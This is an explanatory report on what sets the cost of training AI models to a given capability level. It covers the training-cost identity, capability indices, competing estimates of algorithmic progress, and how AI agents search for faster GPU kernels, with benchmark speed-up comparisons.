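# Automated AI research and the cost per unit of model capability

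## What determines the cost of a given capability

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do the technical work of improving AI systems. Agents do much of this work. These are language models that work through many steps by themselves, writing code, running it and reading the results. Some agents write the low-level programs that run on AI chips, and others look for better ways to train a model. Both kinds of work can lower the cost of reaching a given level of performance, and each affects a different term in a short formula for training cost.

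### What happens in a training run

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a procedure that uses them to predict how a text continues. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are useless. Training then repeats one cycle an enormous number of times. In each cycle, the computer passes a batch of text through the model, compares the predictions with the words that came next, works out which small change to each weight would have improved the predictions, and makes those changes. Developers call this long first stage pretraining. In post-training, which usually follows, the model learns to follow instructions or to solve problems by trial and error.

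Almost all of the calculation in training a model is multiplication and addition. Each multiplication or addition of two numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the compute of a training run is the number of FLOP it takes. (People also use "compute" to mean the chips that do the calculations.) Training takes more compute when the model has more weights or the training text is longer.

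A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on an AI chip. It fetches numbers from the chip's large, slow memory into the small, fast memory beside the arithmetic units, does the calculation and writes the results back. When the numbers arrive late, the arithmetic units sit idle, so two kernels can produce the same answer at very different speeds. Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run puts to useful work. Poor kernels are one reason it stays well below 100%; chips also lose time waiting for data from other chips and recovering from breakdowns. The NeurIPS tutorial *How to Build Agents to Generate Kernels for Faster LLMs* describes efficient kernels as directly saving both money and energy.

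### The cost identity

These quantities fit together as follows:

**training cost = FLOP needed / (peak FLOP per second × utilisation) × price per chip-second**

The division gives the chip-seconds the run occupies, and multiplying by the price of chip time gives the cost. The number of chips does not appear because, in the ideal case, twice as many chips finish the run in half the time at the same cost.

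An invented but plausible run uses 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, roughly the class of Nvidia's H100. At 40% utilisation, the run takes 1.25 × 10¹² chip-seconds, or about 347 million chip-hours. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, it costs about $694 million. The table varies one or two of these assumptions at a time.

| Case | FLOP needed | Utilisation | Price per chip-hour | Chip-hours | Cost |
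|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5 × 10²⁶ | 40% | $2.00 | 347 million | $694 million |
| Faster kernels | 5 × 10²⁶ | 50% | $2.00 | 278 million | $556 million |
| Better training-run design | 1.67 × 10²⁶ | 40% | $2.00 | 116 million | $231 million |
| Both improvements | 1.67 × 10²⁶ | 50% | $2.00 | 93 million | $185 million |
| Dearer chips, no improvement | 5 × 10²⁶ | 40% | $2.35 | 347 million | $816 million |

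Kernel work raises utilisation. Training-run design, meaning the choice of architecture, optimiser, data, schedule and settings, lowers the FLOP needed. The two savings multiply, but they have different limits. Utilisation cannot pass 100%, so no kernel could bring the cost in the example below $278 million. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with a hypothetical kernel efficiency of 50%, which can at most double, and adds that other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may continue to. The two savings also interact in practice. A new architecture may need fewer FLOP but use operations that the chip performs inefficiently, so that lower utilisation offsets part of the saving.

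Chip prices change independently of both kinds of work. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, the hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. That rise alone would increase the cost in the example from $590 million to $816 million. Improving utilisation from 40% to 50% over the same months would have reduced the cost only to $653 million. Short-term hire is more expensive. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reports that Nebius, a cloud provider, raised its on-demand H100 price from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October 2026.

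A developer that owns its chips pays no rent, so its hourly cost has to be estimated another way. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimates it from depreciation. The method takes the value of the chips, servers and networking when training begins, and charges the run for the value they lose while it lasts. It assumes a loss of 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, which its formula converts into a charge of about 32% of the starting value per year of use. Hardware worth $40,000 per chip, for example, would cost $1.47 per chip-hour. Rental prices in 2026 make the assumption of steady decline look weaker. Even six-year-old A100 chips cost more to rent than they had in January of that year, according to data published by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and reported in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*.

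### Measuring capability

The number of FLOP needed is defined only relative to a target level of performance. The performance measure closest to the training process is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next word or word-piece in a test text. A model that gives the correct next word a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 on that word; at one quarter, the loss is 1.39. Loss can be measured exactly and with little compute, but nobody knows how much more useful a model becomes when its loss falls by a tenth.

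Benchmarks measure usefulness more closely. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and the score is usually the percentage that a model gets right. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, points out that this average implicitly treats every question as equally informative about capability. A benchmark also stops distinguishing between models once most of them score near 100%, and a very hard one doesn't distinguish weak models from middling ones because both score zero.

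The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one number per model. Its formula, set out in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, is

**expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))**

where C is the model's capability, D the difficulty of the benchmark and α its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope fixes how sharply scores climb around that point. Two benchmarks called WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model that moves from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from a large table of scores. It puts in no information about dates or compute, which matters here, because an index with compute built into it would be useless for finding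 out how much capability a given amount of compute buys.

The resulting number has no natural unit. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, shows that the predicted scores stay the same if the same amount is added to every C and every D, or if every C and D is multiplied by some factor and every slope is divided by it. The zero point and the size of a unit therefore have to be chosen. The paper set the difficulty of the WinoGrande benchmark to zero, which put GPT-5 at 2.65 and the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81. The index now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. GPT-5's number is thus 46% higher than Sonnet's on the first scale and 15% higher on the second, and neither percentage is meaningful. Epoch AI's *FAQ* also says that the absolute values are not meaningful.

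Whether equal increases in score represent equal gains in capability is more contentious. The FAQ says that a ten-point gain should in theory be as impressive from 100 to 110 as from 140 to 150. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* replies that this follows from the index's assumption that the S-shaped curve in its formula has the same basic shape for every benchmark. Without that assumption, the scores only rank the models. METR, an evaluation organisation, uses another popular measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a set success rate. When the ECI was launched, five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon, so the same series of models shows linear growth on the ECI and exponential growth in time horizon.

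This objection invalidates any figure in dollars per ECI point. It matters much less when asking what a stated level costs, since that only requires judging whether a model has reached the level. "Cost per unit of capability" is therefore best understood as the cost of a stated level. Even so, two models with equal scores may have different strengths. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models scored higher on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and lower on one that involved images.

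### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

Cunningham and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute required to reach a given level of capability. If it doubles, half the compute is enough. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and the reason for multiplying them is visible in the equation that Ho and colleagues fit to their data:

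**C = k log F + b**

Here F is the training compute, k is the gain in capability from scaling up, and b is the quality of the algorithms. The equation can also be written C = k log(F × e^(b/k)), where e^(b/k) is the algorithmic efficiency and F × e^(b/k) is the effective compute. Tripling the efficiency therefore raises capability as much as tripling the compute.

In this equation, the "algorithmic" term b includes any improvement that compute does not explain. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that much of this improvement comes from better training data, though by its own account the essay relies more on experience than on detailed evidence. The distinction hardly matters for the cost identity, because better data lowers the FLOP needed just as a better optimiser does. A more serious problem is that the equation assumes the same proportional saving at every scale.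 Ho and colleagues had too little data to test this assumption, but experiments by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggest that much of the historical gain depends on scale.

Efficiency measured in FLOP also excludes improvements to kernels. In the worked example, better kernels save $138 million, but the run still takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so algorithmic efficiency is unchanged. Measured in time, the run on 100,000 chips shrinks from 145 days to 116. Published figures sometimes mix the two measures. Cunningham and colleagues define efficiency by compute, but illustrate it with a 700-fold fall between 2019 and 2026 in the training time needed to match the loss of GPT-2, an early language model. A figure based on time includes gains from faster kernels, and from faster chips too unless the hardware stays the same. Faster kernels raise effective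 compute through its other factor, the amount of FLOP, because the same chip-hours deliver more of it.

### Fixed capability, frontier systems and running costs

The cost of a given capability is the cost, at a given date, of training a model to a fixed level of performance. MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures it in compute, by tracking the models that reach a chosen level with less training compute than any earlier model. The standard example of this kind of catching up is the Chinese developer DeepSeek. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, it seemed to match OpenAI's o1 "within months while using less training compute". Estimates of how fast this cost falls differ widely.

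A frontier system is one of the most capable models of its time, so the level needed to qualify rises as models improve. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is scaled so that GPT-5 scores 150. By November 2026, the record was 174, set by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 169 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). A developer that matched GPT-5 that month for a tenth of the original cost would still have been 24 points behind the record.

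A developer at the frontier chooses how many FLOP to use, and it can put any saving toward a more capable model instead of a lower bill. The estimates of Ho and colleagues give a rough idea of how much capability it would gain. Their average value of k is 0.168 on the paper's original scale, and frontier capability on that scale rose by about 0.55 a year. If the developer in the example tripled its algorithmic efficiency and still spent $694 million, its model would gain about 0.18, or four months of progress at that pace. Raising utilisation from 40% to 50% would gain about 0.04, which is less than a month. The value of k is uncertain and ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 across the three families of models that the paper used, so the four months could be three or five. The bill for one run also excludes the experiments that preceded it and, for a developer that buys its own cluster, the far larger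 sum due up front.

Training cost is also distinct from the cost of running the finished model, which its owner pays again with every answer. The NeurIPS tutorial cites an estimate that running models accounts for 80% of the electricity AI uses. Reports of collapsing AI prices mostly concern the cost of running models. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes the price of a given level of performance as falling faster than that of any earlier transformative technology, and the index in *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) tracks the price of AI services, adjusted for quality. These prices can fall without any change in training cost, because providers can accept lower margins or run the model on better chips.

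Developers can trade the cost of training a model against the cost of running it. A small model trained on extra text can match a larger one, and it costs more to train but less to run. Conversely, a reasoning model can score higher without a larger pretraining run by working through each problem at length before it answers, which uses more compute per question. Ho and colleagues list the compute used to answer as one of the factors that benchmark scores depend on. A claim that some level of capability now costs half as much to train is therefore incomplete unless it states how much compute the model may use per answer.

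## How fast the cost of a fixed capability has fallen

Human researchers were reducing the compute needed for a given capability long before AI agents began to help, so only savings beyond that existing trend can be attributed to automation. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, the $694 million run in the earlier example would cost $231 million a year later with no agents involved. Published estimates of the yearly fall mostly lie between 1.6× and 60×. They differ partly because the data are poor and partly because studies use the same name for different quantities.

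### Fitting a trend to published models

The most cited estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, recording each model's number of weights N, the length of its training text D, its publication date and its loss on a standard test text. They started from a scaling law, an equation that predicts loss from these two sizes:

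**L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β**

E is the loss that no model can avoid, and the other letters are constants. The paper then multiplied N and D by factors that grow exponentially with the publication date, so that a later model counts as having more weights and more text than it actually has. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the growth rates of the two factors sum to the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency. The compute needed for a given loss halved about every 8 months (95% confidence interval 5 to 14 months), a fall of close to 3× a year. The estimate covers only pretraining, and its data end in 2023.

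This method attributes any improvement that size does not explain to the passage of time, and it assumes that all developers at a given date are equally skilled. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows that if developers with large datasets are systematically better or worse than the rest, the fit will misestimate how much extra data helps, which biases the time trend in one direction or the other. Experiments that vary the amount of data and keep the algorithm fixed suggest that the fit underestimates the value of data. Whitfill's first-pass correction implies that it overestimates the logarithmic growth rate of algorithmic progress about ninefold. If that correction held for the whole estimate, 3× a year would shrink to about 1.13×. Anson Ho, first author of the criticised paper, has called this "potentially quite a devastating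 rebuttal".

Fits to broader measures of capability give higher figures. The 2025 benchmark paper by Ho and colleagues uses the equation from the previous section, C = k log F + b. It estimates k from families of models that share a recipe but differ in size, then calculates the efficiency gain from the rise in b over time. Its main result is about 6× a year. Small errors in k change this result a great deal because the gain is e^(Δb/k), where Δb is the change in b. If b rises by 0.30 a year, the gain is 6× with the paper's average k of 0.168, 4.5× at the top of its range for k, and 12× at the bottom. A different statistical fit to the same kind of data gave 20×.

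*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates algorithmic progress from METR's time horizons, which doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, or grew 3.3-fold a year. Within two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, 10% more training compute was associated with a horizon about 4.5% longer. Given that relationship, effective compute would have had to rise about 14-fold a year to produce the observed growth in horizons. Physical compute rose roughly fourfold a year, which leaves a factor of about 3.4 for algorithms. The paper's own calculation gives 3.5×, with a 95% interval from 1.9× to 37×. This figure includes some post-training, and a time horizon is closer to economic usefulness than a loss is. But two model families are weak evidence for the relationship between compute and horizon, on which the estimate depends.

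### Comparing models with equal scores

A more direct method is to fit a line to the successive record lows in the training compute used to reach a given capability level. Aaron Scher of the MIRI Technical Governance Team did this for models from 2023 to 2025, using scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another composite of benchmarks. He estimated a separate rate of decline for each capability level. The median rate was 16× a year, and the average, with weights he chose by judgement, was nearly 60×. He expected about 20× for the following year.

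Each line is based on a handful of models, so two releases close together can produce absurd rates. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training compute. Repeated every month for a year, that fivefold gain would compound to 244 million-fold. Ho gives this example in his essay for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, and doubts that it reflects real software progress.

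Distillation also raises the catch-up rate. A developer distils a model by training a smaller one on its outputs. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities for 3% of the training compute. The usual cost estimate includes the small model's training run but not the teacher's. Distillation produces a real saving for a developer that wants to match an earlier frontier model, but it doesn't help one that wants to surpass the best existing model, because no teacher exists yet. Distillation is probably only part of the explanation, since some studies try to exclude distilled models and still find very fast progress.

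Ho guesses that the compute needed for a fixed capability falls about 10× a year, including progress in post-training, but says his estimate might change from day to day. Most estimates capture little of the progress in post-training, because developers rarely publish how much compute it takes. On the other hand, developers train their models to do well on benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is on other work. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 and scores far higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. This single comparison works out to a smaller gain of 2× to 5× a year.

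| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Halving time | Stated range | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | about 3× | 8 months | 1.5–64× (recalculated later on updated data) | Losses of models from 2012–2023; pretraining only |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | 3.5× | 7 months | 1.9–37× | Time horizons, 2019–2025; includes some post-training |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | about 6× | 5 months | 2–50× | Combined benchmark scores; mostly pretraining |
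| Ho for Epoch AI, 2026 | about 10× | 4 months | 2–50× (80% interval) | Judgement; all training |
| MIRI Technical Governance Team, 2025 | 16–60× | 2–3 months | 2–200× (80% interval around 20×) | Cheapest models at equal scores, 2023–2025; catch-up |

The higher figures rely more on recent models and count more of the training process, so progress may really have sped up. The same pattern could also result from wider use of distillation and training aimed at benchmarks, and the published data are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

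### Prices paid by users

Prices are public, so using them as evidence avoids guesses about training compute. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) compiled current and past prices of running benchmarks. The price of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. To isolate the part due to algorithms, the study looked only at open models, which removes much of the effect of changing competition, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. This left a fall of about 3× a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) puts this component at 3.22× a year for a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, with a 90% interval from 1.54× to 6.75×. That paper gives the price evidence half the weight in its growth model's baseline rate.

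Although this figure matches the 3× from pretraining, Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the two numbers describe quite different processes, and that distillation explains most of the gain in the efficiency of running models. The price of a token (one word-piece of text) can even fall because a developer spent more on training, for example by training a small model on extra text. Token prices can therefore fall whether training costs fall, stay level or rise.

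A cheaper token also doesn't guarantee a cheaper task. A model that charges half as much per token but writes three times as many tokens costs 50% more to use. *The Price of Intelligence* estimated how the price of a completed task changed from April 2025 onward, but could not determine whether it rose or fell. Its central estimate was a rise, but the interval ran from a substantial fall to a rise more than four times as large. The paper had per-task prices for only 14 of the 87 models that were the cheapest for their ability at some point in the period. It also measured each model's token use in July or August 2026 and applied that count to every earlier month. The direction is clearer at the frontier, where *The Price of Progress* found that the price of running the best models rose 3× to 18× a year, as models grew and reasoned at greater length.

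### Re-running old and new methods

If efficiency improved 10× a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet their algorithms have much in common. Researchers can look for the source of such a gain by training old and new designs side by side. Gundlach and colleagues did this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* for innovations from 2012 to 2023.

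The study began with ablations, changing one component of a model at a time and measuring how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. The components included the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule (how the size of the weight updates changes during training), the way the network represents word order, and the normalisation that keeps its internal numbers in a workable range. Most of these changes cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together with the move away from the older LSTM architecture, they cut it by 7.9×, although multiplying the separate savings would have predicted 21.7×. Because improvements overlap, multiplying their individual savings overstates the benefit of adopting them all.

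Gundlach and colleagues found a larger effect when they varied the scale. They compared LSTMs, which read text one word at a time, with Transformers, introduced in 2017, which process the words of a passage in parallel during training. They trained both at sizes from 1.6 million to about 29 million weights, along with a "retro" Transformer without most later refinements, and fitted the avoidable part of the loss to a power of compute, C. It fell as C^−0.093 for the modern Transformer, C^−0.089 for the retro version and C^−0.067 for the LSTM. Most of the change in the exponent therefore came from the Transformer itself rather than from refinements since 2017. To match a Transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows as C^0.39, about 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in compute. In the experiments,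 the advantage was 7.9× at an easy loss target and 29× at a harder one.

The benefit of one other innovation grew with scale. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to use most of any extra compute for a larger model. The Chinchilla paper of 2022 showed that developers should instead increase model size and the amount of training text in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the benefit of this change from the published equations, assuming that developers had followed each rule when it was current.

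At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the paper's figure for compute budgets in 2023, the Transformer contributes 352×, the Chinchilla rule 3.7× and everything else 2.6×. The product is about 3,360×, or 2.1× a year from 2012. The Transformer and the Chinchilla rule, the two scale-dependent changes, account for 88% of the total when measured in orders of magnitude. An earlier version of the paper gave 6,930×, or 2.2× a year, and later work still cites that figure. Gundlach's blog post *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026) reports that the same approach gives only 155×, or 1.58× a year, at 10¹⁸ FLOP.

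The direction of the result is more certain than its size. The large-scale figure extrapolates about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. Changing the gap between the Transformer and LSTM exponents by a quarter in either direction gives a total between 485× and 35,860×, or 1.8× to 2.6× a year. The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage because far fewer researchers worked on scaling it.

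If it holds, much of what looked like a stream of new ideas was a few old ideas becoming more useful as compute budgets grew, and progress would slow if the budgets stopped growing. Small developers would also have gained much less than large ones. The measured rate also depends on which architecture is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger Transformers with mixture-of-experts layers, which use only part of the network for each word. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at a constant 2× relative to an ordinary Transformer. A fast historical rate therefore doesn't imply similar gains for a developer that already uses the better architecture.

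Gundlach tested the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small model to a fixed loss in the least time. He used AI tools to estimate the FLOP behind each record and found an efficiency gain of about 1.6× a year from 2019 to 2026, close to the 1.58× from the historical experiments at a similar scale. But for 2019 to 2023, the period both studies cover, the experiments predict a total gain of 2.85× and the speedrun implies 6.77×. More importantly, the gains in the contest showed no strong dependence on scale. The accumulated improvements gave only slightly larger savings on a model of 124 million weights than on one of 1.5 billion.

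One explanation, which Gundlach credits to Ho, is that the historical study chose its innovations because they had turned out to matter. A method that helped small models but lost its benefit on large ones would never have become famous enough to include. Speedrun contestants, by contrast, choose tricks that work at one small size, so neither sample shows how a typical new idea behaves as compute grows.

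### Better data or better algorithms

All the experiments described so far kept the training data fixed. Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* argues that this leaves out the main cause of progress. He wants forecasters to treat data as a separate term. His best example is Qwen3, which has almost the same architecture and training setup as the much older Llama 2 but performs far better. He attributes nearly all of the difference to Qwen3's dataset, which is larger and much closer to the tasks that benchmarks test. Developers' spending on data also supports his argument. Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell labelled data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, most of it from large AI developers as far as Millidge could tell.

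Millidge proposed training old and new recipes on old and new data with equal compute. Patel and Han (2026) ran a similar test in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They combined public model recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025, trained the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest budget, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. Together they reduced it by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years, well below the 44 that multiplying the two separate factors would give.

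That supports Millidge at small scale, but the balance could be different at the frontier. Small models have little capacity to waste on poor text, so careful filtering may help them more than it helps large ones. Many changes to model design matter because they keep very large runs stable, a benefit that can't be measured in a small run. Gundlach also questions how much of the apparent gain from better data is due to its quality. Later replications of GPT-2 needed between a third and a tenth of the original training text, but OpenAI had probably also repeated its text many times and chosen an inefficient balance between text and model size. He puts the gain from data quality alone at 2× to 4×, though he finds Millidge's view more plausible for specialised tests such as advanced mathematics.

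The answer affects how much agents could add to the trend. Patel and Han report researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that many past improvements in data are of a kind automated researchers could find by filtering the text differently, training a model on it and checking whether the scores rise. However, most of the collections in Patel and Han's study are selections from the same archive of web pages, and the gains from better filtering of a fixed stock of text are limited.

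## How agents write faster kernels

Most estimates of the historical trend count FLOP, so they leave out the savings from faster kernels. Kernel writing suits automation because a computer can compare a new kernel's output with that of a known correct version and time both. An agent can therefore test hundreds of ideas without a human judging any of them. By November 2026, agents were producing kernels that matched or beat expert-written ones on many operations, although the average gain depends heavily on which code researchers compare them with.

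### Why a correct kernel can be slow

A graphics processing unit (GPU), the usual chip for AI, contains many small processors (132 in an H100). Each has its own fast memory, and all share a slower main memory. A kernel is memory-bound when moving the data takes longer than the arithmetic, and compute-bound when the arithmetic takes longer.

Suppose a program adds a constant to each of a billion numbers and then replaces every negative result with zero. Each number takes two bytes, and the chip can move 3 terabytes per second to or from main memory. If each operation has its own kernel, the first kernel reads 2 GB and writes 2 GB, and the second reads that output and writes another 2 GB. Moving these 8 GB takes 2.7 milliseconds. A fused kernel performs both operations while each number is still beside the arithmetic units, so it never writes the intermediate result to main memory. It moves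 only 4 GB, which takes 1.3 milliseconds. Both versions perform the same two billion arithmetic operations, which would take about 0.02 milliseconds even at a tenth of an H100's peak speed.

Fusion helps much less after a large matrix multiplication. Multiplying two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices takes about 1.1 trillion FLOP, or 1.1 milliseconds at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Having the same kernel also replace negative numbers would save about 0.09 milliseconds. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in kernels written by language models. Fusion often reduced their memory use without making them faster.

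Kernels also lose time when the arithmetic units have nothing to do. A processor hides memory delays by switching between many groups of threads, calculating with one group while the others wait for data. The groups share a fixed number of registers, the fastest storage on the chip. If each thread uses too many, few groups fit and the processor often sits idle. Another common mistake is using the wrong arithmetic units. Recent Nvidia chips have Tensor Cores, which multiply small blocks of a matrix at once. A kernel that multiplies matrices on the ordinary cores instead can take up to eight times as long.

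### The loop step by step

The agent usually starts from a short reference program in PyTorch, a standard library for building AI models. PyTorch's *KernelAgent* describes a typical loop:

1. A profiler runs the current kernel and records how fully it uses the memory, registers and arithmetic units.
2. The agent works out from these readings what is holding the kernel back and proposes a change.
3. It rewrites the code and compiles it. If compilation fails, it can read the error message and try again.
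4. A test program gives the new kernel and the reference the same inputs and compares their outputs. It allows small differences, because correct kernels can round numbers differently.
5. If the outputs agree, a timing program runs the kernel 25 times to warm up the chip and then 100 times for the measurement.
6. The system keeps the fastest kernels, discards the rest and records what it learned for the next round.

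Some systems repeat these steps many times. *AutoKernel* (2026) runs 50 to 300 experiments per task and checks that a kernel gives the same output on repeated runs before timing it.

PyTorch's worked example multiplies a matrix by a vector on an H100. The matrix has 2,048 rows and about a million columns.

| Main change | Time |
|---|---|
| Starting kernel, which uses too many registers | 9.52 ms |
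| Handle four rows at a time, with fewer registers | 6.80 ms |
| Keep part of the vector in fast memory for reuse | 6.20 ms |
| Load the matrix in blocks of 32 rows | 4.03 ms |
| Give each row its own small program, so that 2,048 can run in parallel | 1.95 ms |

The final kernel is 4.9 times faster than the starting one, but only 7% faster than the 2.09-millisecond version produced by torch.compile, PyTorch's automatic compiler. Without the profiler data, the same language model reached only 3.20 milliseconds in eight rounds and never tried the one-row design. The system also uses failed attempts to guide its search. After one change slowed a kernel by 37%, it recorded the probable reason and a list of combinations to avoid.

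### Different ways to search

METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering*, from February 2025, used an early form of evolutionary search, which keeps a population of kernels and makes new ones by altering the promising ones. METR's agent worked on eight attempts at a time. Whenever one finished, the system chose an earlier attempt based on its speed and started a new attempt from it, up to 300 times per task for most models. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve and Meta's KernelEvolve also use evolutionary search.

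*CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran a much larger search at Amazon, with over a thousand agents working at once. For each task, the system keeps an archive of every correct kernel and the kernel it came from. A language model acting as controller picks a kernel from the archive or asks for a new design, and gives another agent one direction to try.

The archive keeps slow kernels because a redesign often performs badly at first. In one task, new attention code reduced the speed-up over the benchmark's baseline from 9.71× to 1.52×. Two rounds later the new design had reached 13.97×, and its descendants reached 27.36×. Of the 235 best kernels, 75 descended from a kernel that, when the search built on it, was more than 10% slower than the best one known.

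The number of agents mattered less than how quickly they could test their ideas. Early in the run, agents queued for GPUs that were only about 13% busy, largely because each agent held a chip while it compiled code. Moving compilation elsewhere and making several other fixes raised the number of kernels tested per hour 3.6-fold. Speed also explained the controller's advantage over a search that followed a fixed rule. Given equal time, the controller did better on 35 of 38 tasks, but it also made 2.4 times as many correct attempts. The two were about even when they had made the same number of attempts.

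Evolutionary search leaves the language model unchanged. In *CUDA Agent*, Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead trained a model through reinforcement learning, which makes the model more likely to take actions that earn a high reward. They created 6,000 practice tasks, mainly by chaining up to five PyTorch operations, and left out any that closely resembled the test tasks. The model could take up to 200 turns to profile, write and test each kernel.

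An incorrect kernel earned a reward of −1. A correct one earned 1, or 2 if it took at least 5% less time than ordinary PyTorch, or 3 if it also beat torch.compile by that margin. Dai and colleagues did not use the speed-up itself as the reward because some tasks allow far larger gains than others, which would have biased training toward easy tasks. The first attempt at training collapsed after 17 steps. Code in CUDA, Nvidia's language for programming GPUs, made up less than 0.01% of the model's original training text, so the model assigned very low probabilities to much of what it needed to write. Training it first on single attempts, and then on its own successful runs as an agent, solved the problem.

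After this training, the model's kernels ran 2.11 times as fast as torch.compile's, up from 0.69 times. Claude Opus 4.5's kernels ran 1.46 times as fast as torch.compile's on the same tasks. Developers could also use a trained model inside an evolutionary search.

Other systems divide the loop among several agents. In PyTorch's system, separate agents read the profiler data, diagnose the bottleneck and suggest fixes, and several workers then try different fixes in parallel. *Speeding up GPU kernels by 38% with a multi-agent system*, by Lin, Modi and colleagues, describes a joint run by Nvidia and Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools. A planning agent distributed 235 tasks among workers and shifted effort between tasks as results came in. The run took three weeks on 27 Nvidia B200 chips.

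### Speed-ups and their baselines

Many published results use KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks that Anne Ouyang and colleagues released in 2025. It contains 100 single operations, 100 short chains of operations and 50 complete models. Nvidia's SOL-ExecBench draws its 235 tasks from 124 real models and covers both training and running models. Researchers usually summarise results as the geometric mean of the speedups, so a kernel that doubles the speed and one that halves it cancel out.

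The table also includes *KernelOPT* (Poddar, Prasad and colleagues, 2026), which ran a profiler-guided search on all of KernelBench and timed each finished program as a whole.

| Source | Tasks and chip | Baseline | Mean speed-up | Faster than baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, 2025 | 219 tasks, mostly from KernelBench; H100 | PyTorch reference code; failures count as 1× | 1.81× | 69–95% of tasks, depending on the model |
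| Dai and colleagues | 250 KernelBench tasks | torch.compile | 2.11× | 97% |
| PyTorch | 100 single operations from KernelBench; H100 | torch.compile, default setting | 1.56× | 65 of 100 |
| Poddar and colleagues | 250 KernelBench tasks; H200 | torch.compile, tuned setting | 1.40×, 1.15× and 1.07× by level | 70 of 250, by more than 3% |
| Lin and colleagues | 235 SOL-ExecBench tasks; B200 | PyTorch code optimised by a single agent | 1.38× | 149 of 235 |
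| Qu and colleagues | 209 SOL-ExecBench tasks; B200 | The benchmark's optimised PyTorch code | 4.40× | 207 of 209 |

The choice of baseline can affect the measured speed-up more than the quality of the kernels does. In their own tests, Qu and colleagues found their kernels to be 11.2 times faster than torch.compile, but the same kernels were only 4.47 times faster than the benchmark's baseline. Most of the gap arose because torch.compile was about 2.1 times slower than that baseline on these tasks, and the rest because the team's chips ran at a higher clock speed than the benchmark's.

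Poddar and colleagues used as their baseline a torch.compile setting that tries more versions of the code before choosing one. Their mean speedup across all 250 tasks works out to about 1.23×, far below the 2.11× of Dai and colleagues. The two projects also used different models and search methods, so the baseline explains only part of this difference.

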